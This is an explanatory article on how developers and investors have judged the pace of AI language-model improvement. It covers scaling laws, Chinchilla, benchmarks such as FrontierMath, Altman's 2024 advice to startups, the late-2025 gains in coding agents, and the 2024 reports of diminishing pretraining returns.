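# How developers and investors have judged the pace of improvement in AI language models

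## How model improvement is measured, and why developers came to expect it

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2020, the laboratories that build the models, the software companies that build on them and the investors who fund both have had to guess how fast the models will improve. They have had to guess early because data centres and products take years to build. Two views recur. The plateau view is that models will soon improve little, or too little to matter for the decision at hand. The continued-gains view is that they will keep improving at about the recent rate or faster.

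People on the two sides often mean different things by "improve". The measure that first led developers to expect steady progress comes from the training process.

### How a developer makes a language model

The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives passages from web pages, books and computer code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Developers repeat this step over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The computing work, or compute, comes to roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

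A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Post-training makes it better at answering. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In 2023 this stage improved a model's behavior more than its exam scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training.

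That changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. These steps use compute every time someone runs the model. A developer with more chips can therefore put them toward a larger pretraining run, longer post-training or more reasoning when the model answers. The leading laboratories now do all three, though the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining. OpenAI credited both pretraining and reinforcement learning when it introduced its flagship model of September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*.

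### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average error in a model's next-token predictions on text it did not see in training. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, which gives the loss in units called nats, a probability of 1 scores 0, one half scores 0.69, and one in a hundred scores 4.6. Lower is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

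Developers like this measure because they can use any text the model hasn't seen, without writing questions or marking answers, and because the loss changes smoothly while exam scores jump. But the loss depends on which text the developer chooses and how they split it into tokens, so losses from different laboratories are seldom comparable. It can also never reach zero, because even the best model can't predict with certainty how a person will continue a sentence.

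### The scaling law of 2020

In January 2020 a group at OpenAI set out to find how loss depends on the size of the effort. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. One of the group was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the laboratory Anthropic. They found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Its size, the amount of data and the amount of compute mattered a great deal, and loss fell with each of them along a power law. For compute, divided well between model size and data, the law is

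L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokens in use. The small exponent carries the whole message. Multiply C by ten and the loss changes by a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89: it falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Here is the same arithmetic for an imaginary model that starts at a loss of 3 nats.

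| Training compute | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This can be read as support for the plateau view, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that a power law brings diminishing returns. But the regularity of the pattern impressed developers. It had held across eight orders of magnitude in compute with no sign of bending at the upper end, and the paper concluded that "larger models will continue to perform better".

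The paper explained why the law could not hold forever and roughly estimated the compute by which it would fail. Under the paper's training recipe, the amount of data grows slowly as compute rises, and a limited amount of data puts a lower bound on the loss. The predicted loss reaches that bound at about 1.7 nats, for a model of about a trillion parameters trained with roughly 10^24 operations, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Because the law had to fail by that point, the last row of the table only extends the formula and is not a forecast.

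### The correction of 2022

Along with the law, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models, which turned out to be wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories followed this advice, and for two years they built larger and larger models while most kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens.

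*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revisited the question with over 400 training runs on models of up to 16 billion parameters. The researchers traced much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower as a run nears its end. The 2020 team had used one learning-rate schedule for every run and judged shorter runs by the losses partway through longer ones. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 team underestimated short runs and their estimate favoured larger models too much.

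Their own estimate came out close to an even split: with ten times the compute, make the model about 3.2 times larger and give it 3.2 times as many tokens. They reached it by three methods, one of which fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. E is the part of the loss that comes from language itself and remains however large the model and dataset become. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of the data, disputes the confidence intervals reported with this fit. The team had tested its practical advice, so the advice did not rest on the fit alone.

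The test compared Chinchilla, a new model, with Gopher, an existing one that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, which is a loss about 4% lower. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution about the perplexity result, because a training set four times as large is more likely to include the test passages. Two large runs are also limited evidence for a general law. Still, Chinchilla did better on nearly every test they tried, and it was cheaper to run.

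Developers could learn from this that they could sometimes lower the loss without more compute, by using the same amount better. They could also learn that an extrapolation might correctly predict improvement but be badly wrong about how to achieve it. Gopher's training had taken 5.76 × 10^23 operations, more than half of the amount at which Kaplan and colleagues guessed that their law would break down. The law was approaching a problem with data, and the correction also concerned data.

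The 2022 rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and Gopher at only one or two. It adds that the rule is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run the model, so many developers now train small models, which are cheap to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

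### OpenAI forecasts GPT-4

Earlier scaling laws described models that already existed. With GPT-4, OpenAI used one to forecast how a model it was still training would perform, the clearest early case of a developer doing so. It did this because a very large training run costs too much to tune by trial and error, so a developer has to learn from small runs how the large one will behave.

OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and measured their loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It then fitted a curve to the results of the form L = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is again a floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results from it, the team extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. The finished model's loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted.

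A second forecast was for GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, which is closer to a measure of ability. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming tasks, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had done on them, and predicted GPT-4's results from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. The report shows the prediction for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. It says the other predictions were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

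OpenAI published the forecasts together with the outcome and withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders have only its word that the forecasts came first. The coding forecast was also limited to problems that every model in the series, including the small ones, could solve at least once in a large number of tries, because OpenAI needed those successes to estimate a pass rate. The method can therefore predict how fast an existing ability will become reliable, but not when a new one will appear, since that would involve problems the small models always fail. For loss, though, a correct forecast across a factor of 10,000 in compute is strong evidence, and it gave OpenAI good reason to expect that the next large run would also roughly follow the curve.

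### What a scaling law leaves open

The fitted curve does not show which abilities a model will gain as its loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, leaving open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on tasks that people care about. They compared the smooth fall in loss with economic growth, where the total does not show which inventions produced it.

GPT-4's exam results show how unevenly overall improvement can translate into scores on particular tests. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. On the American school exam in English literature, both models got 2 out of 5. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.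 The GPT-4 Technical Report lists this under abilities that remain hard to predict.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from a model's loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the scores' dependence on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which a forecast of loss does not include. Suppose that two models each give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.30, so their loss on that answer is the same. The first gives the wrong options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and gets the question right because the right answer has the highest probability. The second gives one wrong option 0.40 and gets the question wrong.

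The curve doesn't include prices either. A laboratory can use it to predict that ten times the compute will lower the loss by 11%, but must work out separately whether anyone will pay for the improvement.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, used these gaps to make the best-known case against the scaling bet. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released.

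He argued first that scaling had improved the prediction of words, but that people want comprehension, and nobody had shown that better prediction leads to it. His second argument was that scaling laws are observations and may not hold indefinitely. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was also an observation, and it held for decades before arguably slowing. He also cited early signs of trouble. Studies of models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper had found that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

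The most serious part of the argument concerns rare cases. Marcus describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, because the scene was unlike its training data. He also describes GPT-3 continuing a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker dies. The argument is stronger than Marcus made it, because loss is an average over all tokens. A model can lower its loss substantially by getting better at common continuations while barely improving in unusual situations where mistakes do serious harm. A real fall in loss would then be a poor guide to whether one can trust the system with a car or a patient.

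As a remedy, he proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for every play. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural network in that contest by three to one.

Parts of the essay were soon out of date. One of his examples was truthfulness, but in the same month Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a test of truthful answers, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of compute. GPT-4 then raised the best MMLU score for a general language model from about 71% to 86%. The essay's suggestion that the field was perhaps already near diminishing returns looks wrong for the abilities researchers were measuring. The complaint about trust held up better, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4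 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most human work. The gains since 2022 do not clearly settle that longer-range claim, because developers did more than scale. They used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and they let models write and run ordinary programs as they work, which is a kind of symbol manipulation. But the facts also fit the reply, open to a defender of scaling, that models gained the ability to use such tools from the training Marcus doubted.

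### Benchmarks and saturation

If loss does not settle which abilities a model has, someone has to test for them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. It cannot show which models are better when they all score near zero, or when the best ones all score near the top. The second condition, called saturation, can make progress appear to have stopped, because scores level off whether or not the models are still improving.

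Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 as a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, two of them public. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, and there is no partial credit. The best score at launch was 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems, according to Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's own tests later gave 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*), 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In May 2026 Google DeepMind claimed 48% for a system called AI co-mathematician, but Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that nobody had independently verified the figure.

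On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of all its problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch repaired 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 immediately scored 88% on the new set. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The unrounded score was 97.6%, which would correspond to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

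The scores of 48% and 97.6% are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores on the corrected set are higher across the board, with similar rankings. In the extreme case, where all 19 faulty problems caused the marking program to reject right answers, a flawless solver would have scored only 62% on the old set, so the errors could have hidden much of the ability of the best models. Epoch AI had also raised the amount of text that a model may use on each problem tenfold in November 2025, because models kept running out. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original 48 private problems. That access had no visible effect in the one available comparison, in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI could not see and 25% of those it could. Even allowing for all this, a large gain remains, since scores rose from about 6% to 38% on the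 old set in Epoch AI's own tests.

With only one private problem left to solve, the corrected set could no longer separate the best models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted. Epoch AI already had a successor, dated 1 September 2026 on its page *AI in math*. It consists of 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were still unsolved that August, so there is no answer key and a computer must check the proofs.

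A model with a near-perfect score in mathematics may do less well in other work. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single figure for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate versions for individual fields. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score, 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Other groups do not use a percentage scale. Since March 2025, for example, METR has estimated the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

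### Four claims about improvement

Somebody who says that AI is still improving, or that it has stalled, may be making any of these claims or denying it:

1. Training loss keeps falling as developers spend more compute.
2. Measured abilities keep rising.
3. Models become more useful to the people who use them.
4. The spending earns a return.

The first claim has the strongest theory behind it, but there has been little public evidence for it since 2023, because developers stopped publishing the size and compute of their largest models. Reports in November 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains concerned this claim. The second claim also depends less on the first than it did in 2020. A reasoning model can do far better on hard problems with no change in its pretraining loss, so a stall in pretraining gains would not by itself stop models from improving on those problems.

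Whether higher test scores make a model more useful is harder to check, because usefulness depends on what people are trying to do. OpenAI showed human judges paired answers to 5,214 prompts from its users, and the judges preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. That is a clear win, but a more modest one than a move from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of a bar exam might suggest. How people use AI is another kind of evidence. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

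The fourth claim also depends on costs and competitors. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with the same training compute and was cheaper to run, which shows that returns can improve without extra spending on training. Under the scaling law, however, each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last. An investor could be right about the first three claims and still lose money if a rival reaches the same ability a few months later and sells it for less.

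## April 2024: Altman tells startups to build for better models

Most companies that sell AI products pay a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use its models rather than train a frontier model themselves. A startup that does this can write software to make up for the model's faults or wait for the laboratory to train a better model, depending on how long it expects to wait.

Harry Stebbings, host of the venture capital podcast 20VC, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was not investing in any company that built applications on AI, because he had seen OpenAI's products put such companies out of business. According to the transcript, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, Altman replied that there were two strategies. A startup could assume that the model would not get better and "build all these little things on top of it", or it could assume that models would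 keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of the world should bet on improvement, but said that many startups had done the opposite.

Altman then warned, in The Decoder's summary, that a company that builds only on what GPT-4 can do will probably be overtaken if GPT-5 is as big a leap as GPT-4 was over GPT-3. OpenAI would "steamroll" such companies by doing its ordinary work. He added that a "giant set of startups" would benefit from a much better GPT-5.

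Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested that investors could tell the two groups apart by asking whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite the company. He said companies that would gain from one kept asking OpenAI when the next model was due, and OpenAI didn't hear from the others. Altman gave the example of a medical-advice company that had told him that morning where the model fell short, what other businesses it could open if the model improved, and how many people died for each day of delay.

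### Altman's interest and his evidence

The episode's page, 20VC's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on the Future of Foundation Models* (2024), is dated 15 April 2024 and lists OpenAI's valuation as $90 billion and its revenue as more than $2 billion. Altman had reasons to want people to believe him. A startup that planned its product around GPT-5 would be a ready customer for it, and investors who expect steady improvement are more likely to pay for the chips that OpenAI needs. He also risked little by giving the advice, because a startup that skipped its workaround would bear the loss if the better model came late.

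Altman had evidence that outsiders lacked, because OpenAI's staff work with models before the public sees them. He and Lightcap also criticized the models they were selling. Lightcap said "these models are not that good", and Altman said they were not smart enough to speed up science much. Such criticism is consistent with wanting to sell the next model, but Altman also committed himself to a rough forecast. He expected people to find GPT-6 a useful general tool for research, and thought GPT-8 might carry out some limited research tasks by itself.

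In mathematics this was too cautious. In March 2026, six months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. This was only one problem, but Knuth had been sceptical of generative AI and said he would have to revise his opinion of it.

### When a workaround pays

As a hypothetical example of Altman's advice, suppose a workaround costs $500,000 and brings in $50,000 a month until a new model makes it unnecessary. It makes a profit only if that takes more than 10 months. Suppose also that the new model must complete tasks four times as long as the current one can, which is two doublings. The research group METR estimated in 2025 that task length was doubling about every seven months, and later estimates are closer to four months. Two doublings would take about 14 months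 at the first rate, long enough for the workaround to make a profit, but only about eight months at the faster rate, which is too short.

| Doubling time | Time until the new model | Result if the workaround is ready at once | Result if it takes three months to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | $200,000 gain | $50,000 gain |
| 5 months | 10 months | $0 | $150,000 loss |
| 4 months | 8 months | $100,000 loss | $250,000 loss |

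Two founders who agree about everything except the pace of improvement should therefore make opposite choices. A founder who is unsure whether the pace is seven months or four can weigh the two results by their probabilities. If the workaround is ready at once, it is worth building when the seven-month pace has more than a one-in-three chance. If it takes three months to build, the chance must be above five in six, because the delay uses up months in which the workaround would have earned money.

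Following Altman's advice carries the opposite risk. A startup with $2 million that spends $200,000 a month would run out of money in 10 months. If its product wouldn't work until the same two doublings had happened, the model it needed would arrive after 8 months at the four-month pace. At the seven-month pace it would arrive after 14 months, four months after the company had closed.

In One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, counts eight doublings between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the point in spring 2026 when METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models. That is about one every four and a half months, slightly too fast for the workaround to have been worth building. A founder could not have looked this up in April 2024, because METR did not publish its measure until March 2025. METR's headline figure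 is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few customers will pay for a product that fails the other half. A workaround that catches failures may therefore stay useful for longer than the calculation suggests.

The calculation also treats the cost of the workaround as fixed. Better models shorten a workaround's life, as Altman said, but they also make it cheaper to build. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that coding agents, programs in which a model writes, runs and corrects code, had made code so cheap that having to maintain it or throw it away mattered much less. If an agent cuts the cost from $500,000 to $150,000, the workaround pays for itself in three months and is worth building at either pace.

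### Jasper and its supplier

Jasper is the usual example of a company that OpenAI steamrolled. It sold a tool that used OpenAI's models to write marketing copy, and investors valued it at a billion dollars. *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups* (Olson, 2024) says Jasper's revenue and valuation then fell sharply because most users found they could get the same thing directly from ChatGPT, but it gives no figures for the fall.

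Jasper's fall is weaker evidence for Altman's argument than it looks. According to Artificial Ignorance's *The GPT Era*, Jasper was experimenting with GPT-3 well before most people had heard of it, and OpenAI released GPT-3.5 several months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The newsletter attributes the difference between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT to usability, so the model had not greatly improved that November. OpenAI, Jasper's supplier, had begun selling to Jasper's customers, which can happen to a startup even when models aren't improving.

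Eric Olson runs Consensus, a startup that helps people search scientific papers. He wrote his article in August 2024, just after OpenAI announced that it would enter search. He accepted that some companies were "thin wrappers", which add little to somebody else's model, and that OpenAI would put some of them out of business. But he argued that most companies start that way, and joked that by the same standard Delta is a thin wrapper over Boeing planes. In his view, a startup can add design, features and attention to a narrow problem, and each improvement in the underlying model then improves its product too.

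Olson took Altman to be threatening every startup near OpenAI's path, but Altman had exempted those whose products improve with the model. The two do disagree about what protects a startup when OpenAI enters its market. Olson thought the details of the startup's product would protect it, and cited Perplexity, an AI search startup whose users preferred it to Google's AI summaries. Altman told Stebbings that the lasting advantage would go to the model that is most personal to its user and has "your whole life context". A small company would find it hard to compete with such a model.

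### Products that gained from better models

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a clearer case of a product whose value rose with the model inside it. Paul Ford, a writer and programmer who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times in February 2026 that Claude Code had always been a helpful assistant but suddenly got much better in November 2025. He had since used it on a $200-a-month plan to clean up a large data set for a friend, a job he said his old firm would have charged $350,000 for at full 2021 prices. Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by December 2025, according to snowan's notes on Willison's review of the year, in *2025*.

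Users of such a product may have to remove instructions as the model improves. In July 2026 Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who advised users to stop dictating how the newest models should work. A programmer might tell the model to run automated tests for large features and skip them for small design changes. Wu and Shihipar thought it better to let Claude Fable decide when a test was worth writing. Such a rule is a kind of workaround, and with a good enough model it can do more harm than good.

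Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, took a different approach and works with models from several laboratories. The company can see which suggestions programmers accept and whether they keep the code its agents write. According to Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model*, Cursor uses some of this data to train its own models and the rest to make better use of the models it rents, for instance by learning which one suits which task. These lessons stay useful when a better model comes out, so Cursor would easily pass Lightcap's test.

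Lightcap's test does not cover a startup's relations with its supplier, and a company that bets correctly on better models can still lose access to them. Hofferber (2026) reported in September that SpaceX, which has a rival AI laboratory, had acquired Cursor and that OpenAI was pulling its models from the editor. OpenAI had proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

The models may also improve in a way that best suits the supplier's own product. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on the independent coding agent Pi, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, unlike older Claude models, sometimes added invented fields when they used Pi's tool for editing files. Pi then had to reject the edit and request it again. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's editing tool, and that this made them worse at using other people's. If he is right, a third-party product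 can need new workarounds because the model has improved.

### November 2025, as programmers saw it

Ford was one of many programmers who dated the change to the same few weeks. Willison, who helped create the web framework Django and has written about language models almost daily for years, wrote on 4 January 2026 that the autumn's models from OpenAI and Anthropic felt like an inflection point (Willison 2026). He thought they had become slightly better, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly handle much harder coding problems.

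A small improvement can have this effect when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right in a row and cannot recover from a mistake. If it succeeds at each step 97% of the time, it finishes the task in about 22% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in about 61%, so a two-point gain is enough to make a tool that usually fails work most of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real agents catch some of their own errors.

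Benchmark scores at the time gave little warning. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software, OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the day before, scored 76.2%, and Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed within a week. Willison recalls in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that the "best" model changed hands five times that month. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he headed his post with a complaint that new models were getting harder to evaluate. He called it an inflection point only after several weeks of use.

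Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it more strongly, writing in February that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". In Willison's account in Lenny's Newsletter, the agents went from "mostly works" to "actually works". The difference matters to a startup because Willison's account implies there was already a product to sell before November, while Karpathy's implies there was hardly one.

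Much of this testimony comes from Willison's page of posts about the November inflection, so it leans towards people who noticed one. Some of them had been sceptics, which makes their accounts more credible. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatre lighting and sound, had checked on AI coding from time to time for two years and thought it was garbage. Then he used Claude Code to build a polished lighting program in a few days. The program was for an audience of three people, so he could never have justified writing it by hand. He warned that the tool would also help bad programmers write bad programs faster.

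The evidence is firmer where a computer can check the result. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, had an agent try about 120 experiments on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software for generating web pages. The agent found enough small improvements to make Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark, even though hundreds of people had already tuned the code. The project also had 974 automated tests to catch anything the agent broke, but most work outside software has no such tests.

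Willison considered November 2025 an inflection point, and he called April 2026 a new one because companies' spending on coding agents had begun to show in the laboratories' revenue. On 24 November 2026 he published a post titled *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*.

### The "good enough" dispute of 2026

Once the tools worked, some of their users saw less need for better ones. In *AI tribalism*, the programmer Nolan Lawson (2026) wrote in January that Claude Code now produced about 90% of his code. A year earlier, he had thought language models unsuitable for serious software. He could not tell whether to credit the model, its training or the design of Claude Code, but he was sure that the models "don’t have to get better" and that the tools would be worth using at twice the price. This is an unusual plateau view because Lawson argued that a programmer could do without further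 improvement, without predicting that improvement would stop.

For some tasks, AI labs' prices support his view. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range model, at a tenth of the per-token price of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that Terra was much faster than Astra and about as good at reading images and operating a computer, though somewhat worse at most other things. A startup whose product fills in forms would gain little by paying for Astra. The saving grows over time because the price of any given level of ability keeps falling.

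Willison's own practice shows why demand for the best models continues anyway. In July 2026 he told Claude Fable to use its judgement to pick a suitable cheaper model for each coding task and give it the work. When Claude saved the instruction to a file, it added a rule that design, review and difficult judgements should stay with the main model. Willison got a great deal done, and his allowance of Fable ran down more slowly. A programmer who works like this uses less of the top model for each task, but still wants it to be as good as possible because it directs the others. Mollick reports in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* that the cheap open models from China trail the leading American ones by six to twelve months and do not always perform as well as their benchmark scores imply. Whether a cheaper model is good enough therefore depends on the task and on how serious a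 mistake would be.

Foundation Capital, a venture firm, says that models are already improving faster than businesses can reorganise around them. A company has to redesign its work, change what it rewards, satisfy regulators and persuade its staff, and a better model does not remove that work. Foundation Capital concludes that the value will spread across thousands of specialised products instead of going to one laboratory. It invests in such products, so it has as clear an interest in this conclusion as Altman had in his.

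Altman and Lightcap had granted part of the argument in 2024. Altman called societal inertia "a big deal", and Lightcap said that large companies adopt new tools slowly. The dispute was, in effect, over whether a better model can overcome that inertia. Programming is the best evidence that it can. Willison said that within about six months of Opus 4.5's release, companies were surprised by the size of the bills their staff were running up. Fonseca's *LLM April Inflection Point* quotes him as saying that only the audited accounts in Anthropic's and OpenAI's filings to sell shares would show how real the change was.

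But programmers can adopt new tools unusually quickly. Many can try a tool the day it comes out and use automated tests to check within minutes whether it has worked. A hospital that wants to change how it keeps patient records must first retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. If Foundation Capital is right, the next big improvement in models will change hospitals far more slowly than Opus 4.5 changed programming, and a startup that sells to hospitals should worry less about when the next model comes out than about how long its customers take to sign a contract.

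## November 2024: reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains

In April 2024, Altman advised startups on the assumption that OpenAI's next large model would be much better than GPT-4. By May, OpenAI was training that model under the code name Orion. In November, people who had used Orion told reporters that it was a smaller improvement than the company had hoped for, and The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all published stories to that effect within about a week. Investors had reason to care because the case for buying ever more chips depended on the scaling laws, which OpenAI's own researchers had first published.

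The view that progress was reaching a plateau had some precedent. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for as long.

### What unnamed staff described

The Information published the first report. According to excerpts in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the flagship model from a year earlier. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding.

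Bloomberg's story, which TechCentral reprinted, cited two people who said that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September and that Orion had missed the company's target. It did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it with. Months of post-training had not yet made it good enough to release. Bloomberg's sources compared Orion's gain with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so their verdict was the harsher one.

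Google and Anthropic reportedly faced the same problem as OpenAI. Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. One person said that Anthropic's planned top model, Claude 3.5 Opus, did better on evaluations than the older Opus, but by less than expected given its size and cost. Anthropic had also removed "coming soon" from web pages about the model. A spokesman said this was a marketing decision to list only models that customers could use.

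These sources were all anonymous, and the stories contain no test scores or loss figures. The three newsrooms may also have spoken to some of the same people, so their stories are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Still, the accounts are specific and cover three companies, and employees seldom gain by criticizing their own company's next product.

The employees described disappointment, though, and a model can disappoint people while following the scaling law exactly. Under the 2020 law, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly, so anyone who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4's was not basing that expectation on the law.

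Reporters heard two explanations for the smaller gains. The first was a shortage of good data. The laboratories had already collected most of the easily available web text, and text written by other models had not filled the gap. Lila Tretikov, a former deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, told Bloomberg that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than quantity, and that data with both qualities was hard to get without human guidance. The second explanation was cost. Amodei had said that training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2024 and would cost $100 billion in the coming years, a price that a modest improvement may not justify.

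### Sutskever on the record

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That is Reuters's paraphrase; in the direct quotation, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that everyone was now looking for the next thing. He also said that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever, so he had not given up on scaling altogether.

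People took notice because Sutskever had been one of the strongest believers in larger models. He also stood to benefit from the new view, because his laboratory had far less money than OpenAI or Google and would compete better if progress depended more on ideas than on chips.

### The replies

Altman replied on X, "There is no wall." OpenAI had declined to comment on the stories, and he did not dispute any particular claim about Orion. His company needed investors to keep paying for larger computers, so his bare denial was weak evidence. He had also just told Reddit users that GPT-5 would not arrive that year and that the next breakthrough would probably be agents, which suggests he was not counting on a larger model alone.

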